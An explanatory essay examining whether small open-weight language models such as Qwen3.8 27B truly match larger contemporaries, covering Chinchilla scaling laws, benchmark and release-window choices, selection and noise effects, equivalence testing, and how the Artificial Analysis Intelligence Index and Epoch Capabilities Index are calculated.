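# Do smaller open-weight language models match larger ones released at the same time?

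## What the question means and why size should matter

In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, a language model with 27 billion parameters, scored within one point of models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters on the Intelligence Index, an average of test results that the company Artificial Analysis publishes. In *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) called it "a truly astonishing model".

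### The terms

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts and the model uses to compute these probabilities. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* classifies open-weight models with 4 to 40 billion parameters as "small" and those with more than 150 billion as "large".

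Open-weight means that anyone can download a model's parameters, or weights, though the developer may keep the training code and data secret. Outsiders can therefore count the parameters, which nobody outside OpenAI can do for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model that tied with Qwen3.8 27B in August. Published counts vary slightly. For GLM-5.2, the 753-billion model, the developer Z.ai lists 744 billion on its repository page, *GLM-5*, while the research firm SemiAnalysis reports 753 billion from the downloadable files. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the other large model, is listed at 1.6 trillion in its preview version and 1.7 trillion in the August version. These differences are too small to affect the comparisons below.

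Architecture creates a much bigger ambiguity. Qwen, the Alibaba team behind the 27-billion-parameter model, describes it as dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token. The two large models are mixtures of experts (MoE). *Assembly of Experts* (2025) explains this design using an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. Some of its layers consist of many parallel blocks, called experts. For each token, a router selects 8 of 256 experts, which work alongside shared experts that process every token. DeepSeek-V3 therefore has 671 billion total parameters but only 37 billion active parameters, the ones it uses for any one token. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro have about 28 and 63 times as many total parameters as Qwen3.8 27B, but with 40 and 49 billion active parameters, each uses less than twice as many per token.

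Training has two broad stages, pre-training and post-training. Pre-training repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters, over a very large body of text, to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), reports pre-training on 33 trillion tokens for V4 Pro and 32 trillion for the smaller V4 Flash. Post-training is everything after that. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other domains, using selected examples and then reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that meet some criterion. It then trained a single model to reproduce the specialists' behavior. The models on leaderboards have normally been through both stages.

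A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. MMLU, for example, consists of exam-style questions on 57 academic subjects. A vintage is a period of release, and two models share one if they came out within a stated window. The window needs to be stated because the answer can depend on it. Alibaba released Qwen3.8 27B on 14 August 2026. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June, according to *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026). The two models share a vintage under a three-month window but not under a one-month window.

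### The scaling law

The main reason to expect larger models to be better is an empirical regularity known as a scaling law. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted one formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. L is the loss at the end of pre-training, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A/N^a is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text.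 Both terms shrink as N and D grow, but more and more slowly.

The 2022 constants were E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, a = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and b = 0.2849. Other researchers have since revised this fit, but it is good enough to show how the formula behaves. If two dense models, one with 27 billion parameters and one with 270 billion, are both trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the size penalty is 0.118 for the smaller model and 0.054 for the larger. The data penalty is 0.142 for both. Their losses are about 1.95 and 1.89, so having ten times the parameters lowers the loss by 0.064, or roughly 3%. This means the larger model assigns the correct next token about 7% more probability, as a geometric average.

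Because the formula adds the two penalties, a model can make up for a large penalty of one kind with a small penalty of the other. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by comparing two models. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla, which gave the formula its usual name, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The two took about the same amount of computation to train, which is roughly 6 × N × D. With the 2022 constants, Chinchilla's smaller size raised its predicted loss by 0.032 relative to Gopher's, and its extra data lowered it by 0.078. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every task they tried.

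To match the 270-billion model, the 27-billion model has to cut its data penalty from 0.142 to 0.078, which takes about eight times as much text, or 11 trillion tokens. That is well within what developers now use. But the data penalty cannot go below zero, so no amount of text can bring the smaller model's loss below E + A/N^a. Once the larger model has trained on more than about 23 trillion tokens, its own data penalty is smaller than the 0.064 gap, and the 27-billion model can't catch up.

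How soon that limit arrives depends heavily on the constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a published figure and found that the 2022 constants fitted them poorly. The original team confirmed that their fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding in the printed paper made the fit worse. Besiroglu and colleagues' replacement constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. The table shows the example worked with both sets.

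| Constants | Gap in loss, 27B against 270B | Data penalty at 1.4 trillion tokens | Tokens the 27B model needs to catch up | Catching up is impossible once the 270B model has trained on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 0.064 | 0.142 | 11 trillion | 23 trillion tokens |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 0.063 | 0.075 | about 180 trillion | 2.3 trillion tokens |

The gap due to size hardly changes, but the text needed to close it rises from 8 times as much to about 130 times as much, which is several times more than DeepSeek used for V4 Pro. The token figures in the bottom row are uncertain, since the standard error on B alone is 1,293, and I would trust them only to the order of magnitude.

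The revision also changed the advice on how to divide a fixed compute budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows mathematically why the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays nearly constant when a and b are about equal. That ratio is about 70 with the 2022 constants and about 20 with the revised ones, which matches the ratio used to train Chinchilla. Developers of small models now deliberately train on far more tokens per parameter, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, because a small model is cheaper to run.

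The doubts about the formula go beyond the values of its constants. The worked example lies outside the range of the 2022 experiments, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse as the jump in computation grows. Because the formula adds the effects of size and data, it also implies that the gap between two sizes stays the same however much text both models get. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues tested this in *Skaling* (2026) on 404 training runs, with models of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters. They found that increasing size and data together lowers the loss by more than the separate effects would suggest. They propose L = (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k + E, which reduces to the Chinchilla formula when k is 1. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) found the same kind of interaction in a separate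 set of runs. If these findings are right, the larger model's advantage grows as both models get more text, and the smaller model's loss still has a floor set by its size.

All of these formulas describe models trained on the same body of text with the same method. Better text or a better architecture changes the constants, so a small model from one company can have a lower loss than a large model from another.

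### From loss to benchmark scores

Whether a loss gap of 0.064 is negligible depends on which tokens it comes from. Loss is an average over every token, and many tokens are easy for both models, such as the end of a stock phrase or a closing bracket. The gap might be spread thinly over all tokens, or it might come mostly from the few that carry a name, a date or a step in a calculation. Benchmark questions tend to depend on tokens like those.

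Gopher and Chinchilla show that a difference in loss can affect some benchmarks much more than others. Using the 2022 constants, their predicted losses differ by 0.046. They tied at 81.8% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense. Chinchilla led by 1.6 points on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. Its lead was 7.6 points on MMLU and 10.7 on the harder part of RACE, a reading comprehension test.

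There is also no general rule for converting lower loss into higher task scores. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores on only 18 of them improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, scores were noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, or got worse at some point. Changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which of two training sets looked better.

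Equal losses are somewhat more informative than unequal ones. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) builds on a finding that models with the same loss have the same capabilities, even if their sizes and architectures differ, provided that they were pre-trained on the same data. Rival companies rarely pre-train their models on the same data. Post-training also changes benchmark scores, and the scaling law doesn't account for it.

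### Three different questions

"Small models now match large ones" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one is often quoted in support of another.

The claim that small models match large ones can mean that a new small model beats an old large one, which is clearly true. Scientific American's *Where AI Is Now* (2025), citing Stanford University's annual AI Index, reported that the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion by 2024. But two years of better data and methods separate those models, so the comparison mostly measures progress in the field. Leaderboard scores from different dates are also hard to compare, because the tests change. Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index in use on 17 August and 20 on version 5.0.2, as read in December 2026, although the model had not changed.

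The question can also mean whether a small model matches a large one released at about the same time. People claimed this in August 2026, and it is the only one of these questions that a reader can answer directly from a leaderboard, by comparing the scores of two models released within the window on the same version of the index. That comparison may be all someone needs to choose a model to run.

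Or it can mean that size would make no difference if all else were equal. Testing that causal claim requires models that differ only in size. Training runs like those Videau and colleagues analysed come close, and larger models reach lower loss in them, but nearly all the models in those runs are far smaller than the ones on leaderboards. Among released models, the best approximation is a pair from the same family, such as DeepSeek's V4 Flash and V4 Pro, which have 284 billion and 1.6 trillion total parameters and were trained on almost the same number of tokens. In the scores DeepSeek published for the two models before post-training, Pro led by 1.4 points on MMLU, 5.2 on its harder successor MMLU-Pro, and 8.9 on MultiLoKo, which tests local knowledge in many languages.

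A smaller model can match a larger one released at the same time even if size helps when all else is equal. If Alibaba trained its 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on better text than Z.ai used for GLM-5.2, or prepared it better for the kind of task in the index, the two could tie even though a larger Qwen model made the same way would have beaten both.

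## Choosing which models to compare

Anyone testing whether small models match large ones has to choose a release window, a measure of size, the models to compare, the settings for running them, and the largest difference in score that will count as a match. These choices are best made in that order and before looking at any scores, because someone who chooses afterwards can make almost any small model appear to match a larger one.

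### The release window and the measure of size

Comparing models released far apart mixes progress in the field with the effect of size. The best open-weight model in mid-February 2026 scored 50 on the early-2026 version of the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B* (2026). By the end of April, two newer models had reached 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). A small model released ten weeks after the larger model it is compared with could therefore have gained about four points from its later date alone. Limiting the gap to one month cuts that to less than two points but leaves fewer models to compare.

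Which of two models counts as smaller can depend on whether size is measured by total or active parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, an MoE model, has about 15 times as many total parameters as its dense Qwen3.6-27B, but fewer active ones (17 billion versus 27 billion). Alibaba's claims for the 27B model refer to total parameters.

### Siblings, successors and rivals

The best-controlled comparison is between siblings, which are models of different sizes that one developer released as a family within days of each other. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family of February 2026 has a dense 27B model and MoE models with 35, 122 and 397 billion total parameters. Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are also families. Siblings probably share most of their training text, their post-training methods and any preparation the developer did for the tests, and the developer normally tests them with the same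 software.

That still leaves some confounds. Siblings can differ in architecture, number of training tokens and how much work the developer put into each. The developer may also have trained the small model on the large one's outputs (distillation), in which case part of the small model's score comes from the large one.

Siblings can also be too close in size to show its effect. Gemma 4's 31B and 26B models have similar total parameter counts, but the 26B model is an MoE with only 4 billion active parameters. In a table that Alibaba Cloud published in April 2026, the 31B model scores 52.0 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, and the 26B model scores 17.4. The small difference in total size can't explain that gap. Some of it may come from Alibaba's agent software, which Alibaba did not build for Gemma.

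Two models from different generations make a weaker comparison, even if one developer released both in the same quarter. The developer may have improved its data and methods between generations, which would help the newer model whether it is the larger or the smaller of the two.

Comparing models from different developers controls for the fewest differences. The training text, post-training, architecture and preparation for the tests can all differ, and so can the test settings if each developer reports its own scores. Willison's August comparison of Qwen3.8 27B with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro was of this kind, although a single company had tested all three. This is the worst design for the causal question, but it is useful for choosing a model to run. It is also the only design that covers small and large models in general, because a pair of siblings is evidence only about one developer's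 methods.

### Qwen3.6-27B against its predecessor

Alibaba released Qwen3.6-27B on 22 April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 27B*. Alibaba Cloud's announcement, *Qwen3.6-27B*, claimed that the model beat Qwen3.5-397B on every major coding benchmark, including SWE-bench Verified (77.2 against 76.2) and Terminal-Bench 2.0 (59.3 against 52.5), where a model works through a computer's command line. The copy of Qwen's model card, the documentation that accompanies the weights, at Hugging Face's *Qwen3.6 27B* gives the same scores.

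Alibaba (2026) released the 397B model on 16 February, 65 days before the new 27B model. The two count as released at the same time under a three-month window, but Alibaba called the larger one its "previous-generation" flagship. The model card also lists Qwen3.5-27B, which is the same size as the new model and the same generation as the 397B. The headline result can therefore be split into a difference between generations and a difference between sizes.

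| Benchmark | Smaller sibling minus larger (Qwen3.5-27B − Qwen3.5-397B) | New generation minus old, same size (Qwen3.6-27B − Qwen3.5-27B) | Headline comparison (Qwen3.6-27B − Qwen3.5-397B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −1.2 | +2.2 | +1.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | +0.3 | +2.3 | +2.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | −10.9 | +17.7 | +6.8 |
| SkillsBench | −2.8 | +21.0 | +18.2 |
| SuperGPQA | −4.8 | +0.4 | −4.4 |
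| Humanity's Last Exam | −4.4 | −0.3 | −4.7 |
| SimpleVQA | −11.1 | +0.1 | −11.0 |

The first four rows are coding and agent tasks, and the last three are mostly short-answer questions, which in SimpleVQA are about images. On Terminal-Bench, the small model lost by almost 11 points to the large model of the same generation, so the headline win comes entirely from what Alibaba changed between February and April. The gain was not limited to the 27B, since the 35B MoE model also improved on Terminal-Bench, from 40.5 to 51.5. On the last three tests, the new generation scored almost no higher, and the 27B still trails the older 397B.

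Alibaba has a larger Qwen3.6 model, Qwen3.6-Plus, which has presumably improved too. Alibaba launched it on 2 April, and Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-Plus* said smaller open variants would follow within days. It is the natural model to compare with Qwen3.6-27B, but its weights are not public, and Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 Plus* notes that Alibaba has not disclosed its size. Alibaba used the name Qwen3.5-Plus for the 397B model, so the new Plus may be about as large, but that is a guess.

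The one-point win on SWE-bench Verified is weak evidence even of progress. In February, Qwen reported scores of 72.4 for Qwen3.5-27B and 76.4 for the 397B model. By April, the figures for the same two models were 75.0 and 76.2. The gap had shrunk from 4.0 points to 1.2 without any new training, and neither 27B model card gives a reason. The smaller model's score rose by 2.6 points, more than twice the size of the win.

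### Weak opponents and unknown sizes

How good a small model looks depends heavily on which model it is compared with. Design for Online's *Qwen3.6 27B* (2026), a third-party copy of Artificial Analysis's figures from 26 April, lists Qwen3.6-27B at 45.8 on the Intelligence Index. Its predecessor Qwen3.5-397B had scored 45 in February, so the small model was level or slightly ahead. But three large open-weight models came out within days of Qwen3.6-27B. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro scored 54, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52. Qwen3.6-27B was six to eight points behind them.

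Some large models perform unusually poorly for the resources that went into them. Many researchers consider Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 examples, and both came up in an online dispute about how fast the computation needed for training is falling. One analyst had estimated that the least training computation needed to reach each level of the Intelligence Index fell about 60-fold a year by a weighted average and 16-fold by the median. A critic objected that Llama and Grok had set the starting points too high. When the analyst removed both models, the weighted average dropped to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic then accepted that the two models were not the main driver of the result, but still thought the drop from 60 to 44 was significant.

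Two inefficient models therefore had a limited effect on an estimate based on dozens of models, but a single inefficient model can distort a comparison between two. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a week after Grok 3, and it reached the same score band with an estimated training computation that was far lower. Methods had not improved that much in a week. Grok 3 had used its training computation inefficiently. Similarly, a small model that beats Llama 3.1 405B may have beaten an inefficient design rather than overcome a disadvantage in size.

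Proprietary models of unknown size create a different problem. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) compared Qwen3.5 27B with OpenAI's GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting. The comparison is useful to someone deciding whether to pay for GPT-5, but it can't show how much size matters, because OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-5's size and released it half a year before Qwen3.5 27B.

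Setting a rule in advance for which larger models to compare against avoids most of this. One such rule is to include every open-weight model with more than 150 billion total parameters released within a month of the small one.

### The best of many

Comparing the strongest model from each class keeps a weak model from representing its class, but it favours the class with more models. That is usually the small class, because small models are cheaper to train. Suppose 20 small models and 5 large ones come out in the same window, and scores in both classes follow a normal distribution with the same mean and a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 20 independent draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 5 is 1.16 above it. The best small model is therefore expected to score 9.3 points above the mean and the best large one 5.8, a gap of 3.5 points even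 though the two classes have the same distribution of scores.

By the same arithmetic, if the best of the 20 small models equals the best of the 5 large ones, the average small model is probably about 3.5 points worse than the average large one.

The meaning of the 3.5-point lead depends on why scores vary within a class. If some models really are better than others, the winning small model is as good as its score suggests, and users benefit from having it. Its win is still not evidence about size, because the small class had more attempts. If the variation is luck, the lead will shrink when someone tests the winners again.

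In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much luck inflates the top score on SWE-bench Verified, using results for 173 models. They repeatedly drew a random sample of the 500 tasks, ranked the models on it, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. After rescaling for the smaller samples, they estimated that luck inflates the top score by 0.9 points, which lowers the two models tied for first from 79.2% to 78.3%. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those gains were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

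Developers also choose among variants of a model before anyone else sees a score. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, cite the case of Meta, which tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a public comparison platform before releasing the best. If 27 equally good variants each had independent noise of 1.5 points in their scores, the top score would be about 3 points too high.

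Variants of one model tend to fail on the same questions, though, and luck they all share doesn't raise one variant's score above the others. Yang and Chen calculate that testing 27 correlated variants inflates the result about as much as testing 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike the variants are. In the example of 20 and 5, a correlation of 0.5 between models in the same class would reduce the expected lead from 3.5 points to 2.5.

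Chance may be a bigger worry than hidden selection. Yang and Chen also checked 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open-weight models, and found that 391 of the differences lacked statistical support even before adjusting for selection.

Comparing the median model of each class removes most of the advantage a class gets from having more models. A comparison of the best models should include the number of candidates in each class alongside the result.

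### Settings

The choice of settings can change which model scores higher. On version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index (read in December 2026, when a newer version was already in use), Qwen3.6 27B scores 38 with reasoning and 31 without, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 27B vs Claude Sonnet 4.6*. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 397B A17B* lists that older, larger model at 34 with reasoning and 33 without. The smaller model therefore leads by four points with reasoning on and trails by two with it off.

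Scores on agent benchmarks also depend on the hardware used to run them. In *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, Anthropic reported that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by 6 points between its most and least generous hardware setups, nearly as much as the 6.8-point lead Alibaba reported on the same benchmark. Alibaba's notes list one setup for that test, with a three-hour limit, 32 processor cores and an average over five runs, so hardware probably doesn't explain the lead. But hardware could easily explain a gap between scores copied from two developers' announcements. Terminal-Bench has since recalibrated the time, processors and memory for its tasks to reduce this noise.

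The benchmark version and the agent program also need to be the same for every model. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1, Claude Opus 4.7 scores 68.9 with one agent program and 66.1 with another, each with a margin of error of nearly 3 points. One combination of model and agent program scored 12.1 points higher on version 2.1 than on version 2.0.

A model's score changes from run to run, even with identical settings. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 attempts by three models at SWE-bench Verified tasks. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, so a comparison needs several runs of each model.

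### The margin that counts as a match

A test that finds no significant difference between two models does not show that they are equal, because the test may have been too small to detect a difference. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends choosing a margin, the largest gap one would still call "the same", before seeing the data. Two models are equivalent if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference in their scores (small minus large) lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. The small model is non-inferior if the interval's lower end is above minus the margin. Here "matches" usually means non-inferior, since a small model that does better than the large one also counts.

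For example, Qwen3.6-27B leads the larger model by one point on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks. If one model succeeds and the other fails on 14% of the tasks, the standard error of the difference is √(0.14/500), or 1.7 points, and the 95% interval runs from −2.3 to +4.3. This shows that the small model is non-inferior with a margin of 3 points, but not with a margin of 2. The data don't establish equivalence with either margin, nor do they establish Alibaba's claim that the small model is better.

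*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) calculates how many test items are needed to claim that two models are equivalent. The number depends on how often the models get different results, not on how hard the items are. Halving the margin quadruples it. At 14% disagreement, the standard formula gives about 1,300 items for a margin of 3 points, 3,000 for 2 points and 12,000 for 1 point. These figures assume that the models are equal and accept a one-in-five chance that the test fails to show it. SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks, is too small for any of these margins.

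## How an aggregate index is calculated and what its number means

Most benchmarks have too few tasks to show that two models are equal. An aggregate index combines several benchmarks to give a steadier number, but its makers must decide how to weight them. Artificial Analysis sets the weights of its Intelligence Index by hand. The research organisation Epoch AI instead uses a statistical model to estimate the level of ability that best explains all of a language model's scores, and publishes the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

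### The Intelligence Index step by step

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the index, from November 2026. Artificial Analysis runs nine tests itself, with the same prompts and grading for every model, and groups the tests into four categories, each worth 25% of the index.

| Category | Test | What the model does | Tasks | Attempts per task | Weight |
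|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Produces files for simulated office projects | 91 | 1 | 15% |
| Knowledge Work | AutomationBench-AA | Carries out workflows across business apps | 657 | 1 | 5% |
| Knowledge Work | GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long professional documents | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes real open-source software | 132 | 3 | 15% |
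| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Completes tasks on a command line | 66 | 3 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Completes research tasks on a command line | 70 | 3 | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solves research-level physics problems | 40 | 5 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answers factual questions | 3,000 | 1 | 10% for accuracy, 5% for avoiding false answers |
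| General | HLE-Diamond | Answers expert-level exam questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge | 1,000 | 1 | 10% |

Artificial Analysis first turns each result into a score between 0 and 1. For most tests, the score is the share of tasks the model solved, averaged over all its attempts. AutomationBench-AA and FrontierCode also give partial credit.

Several tests are all-or-nothing, which magnifies small differences in reliability. GDP.pdf has 1,275 grading criteria for its 100 tasks, and an answer that misses any one of its roughly 13 criteria gets no credit. A model that met each criterion independently 95% of the time would pass 51% of the tasks, while one that did so 90% of the time would pass 25%. Real criteria are not independent, so the effect is smaller, but a model that meets slightly more of the criteria than another can still score much higher.

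AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating instead of a share of tasks. AI judges compare two models' work on the same task and also check each piece of work against a list of criteria. A statistical fit turns the outcomes into ratings, on a scale where GPT-5.5 at medium effort has 1000 points. Artificial Analysis converts a rating into a score with this formula:

score = (Elo − 500) / 2000

Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. GPT-5.5 at medium effort scores 0.25, and every 100 Elo points add 0.75 points to the index. Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when it adds the model to the index, so later changes to the published rating don't affect the total.

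The index is the weighted sum of the scores, multiplied by 100. A single task can count for far more in one test than in another. Solving one more CritPt problem on all five attempts adds 0.25 points to the index, as much as 75 more correct answers on AA-Omniscience would add through accuracy.

The total is less precise than one would expect from thousands of tasks, because some of the heavily weighted tests are small. If two models get different results on 14% of the tasks in every test, the rate used for SWE-bench Verified above, and each task is treated as pass or fail, the standard error of the difference between their totals is about 1.1 points. The 95% interval is then the observed gap plus or minus 2.2 points. About a third of the variance comes from the 70 tasks of Terminal-Bench-Science. The standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the AA-Briefcase rating. Averaging over several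 attempts reduces the error somewhat, but a different choice of tasks could still easily reverse a one-point lead.

### How the weights can decide the order

The weights matter most when two models have different strengths. In the invented example below, the small model is better at office work and coding, the two models are equal in science, and the large one is much better in the General category, which includes factual questions. The last two columns give their totals under the v5.0 and v4.1 weights. The v4.1 weights were 34% for agent tasks (matched here with Knowledge Work), 24% for coding, 24% for science and 18% for General.

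| Model | Knowledge Work | Coding | Science | General | Total, v5.0 weights | Total, v4.1 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 | 36 | 20 | 16 | 28.0 | 29.9 |
| Large | 32 | 28 | 20 | 36 | 29.0 | 28.9 |

The large model leads by one point with the v5.0 weights but trails by one point with the v4.1 weights. The small model is 8 points ahead in both Knowledge Work and Coding and 20 points behind in General, so it has the higher total whenever the weight of General is less than 0.4 times the combined weight of Knowledge Work and Coding.

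The right choice of an index's weights depends on what someone wants to use the model for, so no single set is correct for everyone. Readers can check a claim that a small model has overtaken a large one by recomputing the totals with a few other reasonable weightings. If the order changes, the fair summary is that the models have different strengths.

### Why scores from different versions are not comparable

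Artificial Analysis revised the index eight times between June and November 2026, including patches. The table shows the main versions, with weights listed in the order agents (or knowledge work), coding, science and General.

| Version | Start (2026) | New or upgraded tests | Tests dropped or replaced | Category weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 | 25, 25, 25, 25 |
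| 4.1 | June | GDPval-AA v2, Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | IFBench, Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom | 34, 24, 24, 18 |
| 4.2 | September | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf, AA-LCR v1.1 | GPQA Diamond | 30, 20, 20, 30 |
| 4.3 | September | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | 30, 20, 20, 30 |
| 5.0 | October | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, CritPt v2 hard subset, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam, original CritPt | 25, 25, 25, 25 |

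The main reason for these changes is saturation, which means the best models all score so high on a test that it no longer separates them. Version 4.0 made the scale harder, and VentureBeat reported that the top models scored 50 or below on it. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, because of saturation. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, for the same reason. Artificial Analysis also wanted more realistic tasks and more private test questions, which developers can't prepare for as easily.

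None of the ten tests in v4.0 remains in its original form in v5.0, so scores from the two versions come from different sets of tests. Even an unchanged model gets a different score when the version changes. Claude Opus 5, for example, scored 63 on v4.1.1 and 51 on v4.3.

A new version of the index changes some models' scores more than others, so subtracting a constant doesn't make scores from different versions comparable. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched v5.0, it reported that the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model had widened from 3 points to 12.

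Dropping saturated tests probably affects especially comparisons between small and large models. If both score near the maximum on a test, it narrows the gap between their totals, and replacing it with a harder test can widen that gap although neither model has changed. A very hard test can also hide differences among weaker models. To make the hard subset of CritPt v2, Artificial Analysis removed 30 of the 70 problems because seven frontier models had solved them on every attempt. Those 30 may include the only problems that small models can solve, in which case small models of very different quality would all score close to zero.

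Other changes are unrelated to difficulty. The old version of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in the index had only text questions. Its replacement, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 questions, 272 of them with images, and Artificial Analysis grades models on all 1,000 even if they can't accept images. A text-only model can lose about 0.8 index points this way if it would have answered 30% of the image questions correctly had it accepted images. GLM-5.2, one of the large models that Willison compared with Qwen3.8 27B, is text-only.

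Even patches to the index can matter when two models are a point apart. For v4.1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the AI models that grade three of the tests and updated a fourth test. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

### Estimating ability with item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) was developed for exams, where students who sat different papers still need comparable marks. Instead of averaging the scores, it estimates how able each student is and how hard each paper is at the same time. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies this to models and benchmarks with one formula:

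expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The right-hand side is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Each model has one capability value, its ECI, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50% on it. The slope sets how quickly the expected score rises as capability increases.

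This makes it possible to compare models that took different tests. Suppose one benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. A model that scores 73% on it has an estimated capability of 150. A model that scores 50% on a benchmark with difficulty 150 gets the same estimate, even if the two models share no benchmarks. The same fit produces both difficulties, and it can place the benchmarks on one scale only if enough models took both tests or other tests that connect them.

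The same gap in ECI can correspond to different percentage-point gaps on different benchmarks. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, which tests machine learning on unusual tasks, with ARC-AGI, which consists of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ.

| Expected result | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
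| Score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A model with an index score of 150 scores 10 percentage points higher on WeirdML and 24 percentage points higher on ARC-AGI than a model with an index score of 145. The two models would score almost the same on a benchmark that is far too easy or far too hard for both.

Epoch AI sets the index's arbitrary scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so these two scores have no uncertainty. Every other model gets a 90% credible interval, a range that contains its capability with 90% probability if the statistical model is right. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with an interval of almost seven points, from 151.5 to 158.4. Epoch AI noted that, when it launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time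 horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a person) that a model can complete at a given success rate. Two models with heavily overlapping intervals could therefore differ in ways that users would notice.

Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90% after normalization. Scores outside that range are little help in placing a model on the index, since a score of 1% only shows that the benchmark was much too hard. Once a model qualifies, the fit uses all its scores. The rule can exclude small models if evaluators test them mainly on frontier benchmarks, where they score close to zero.

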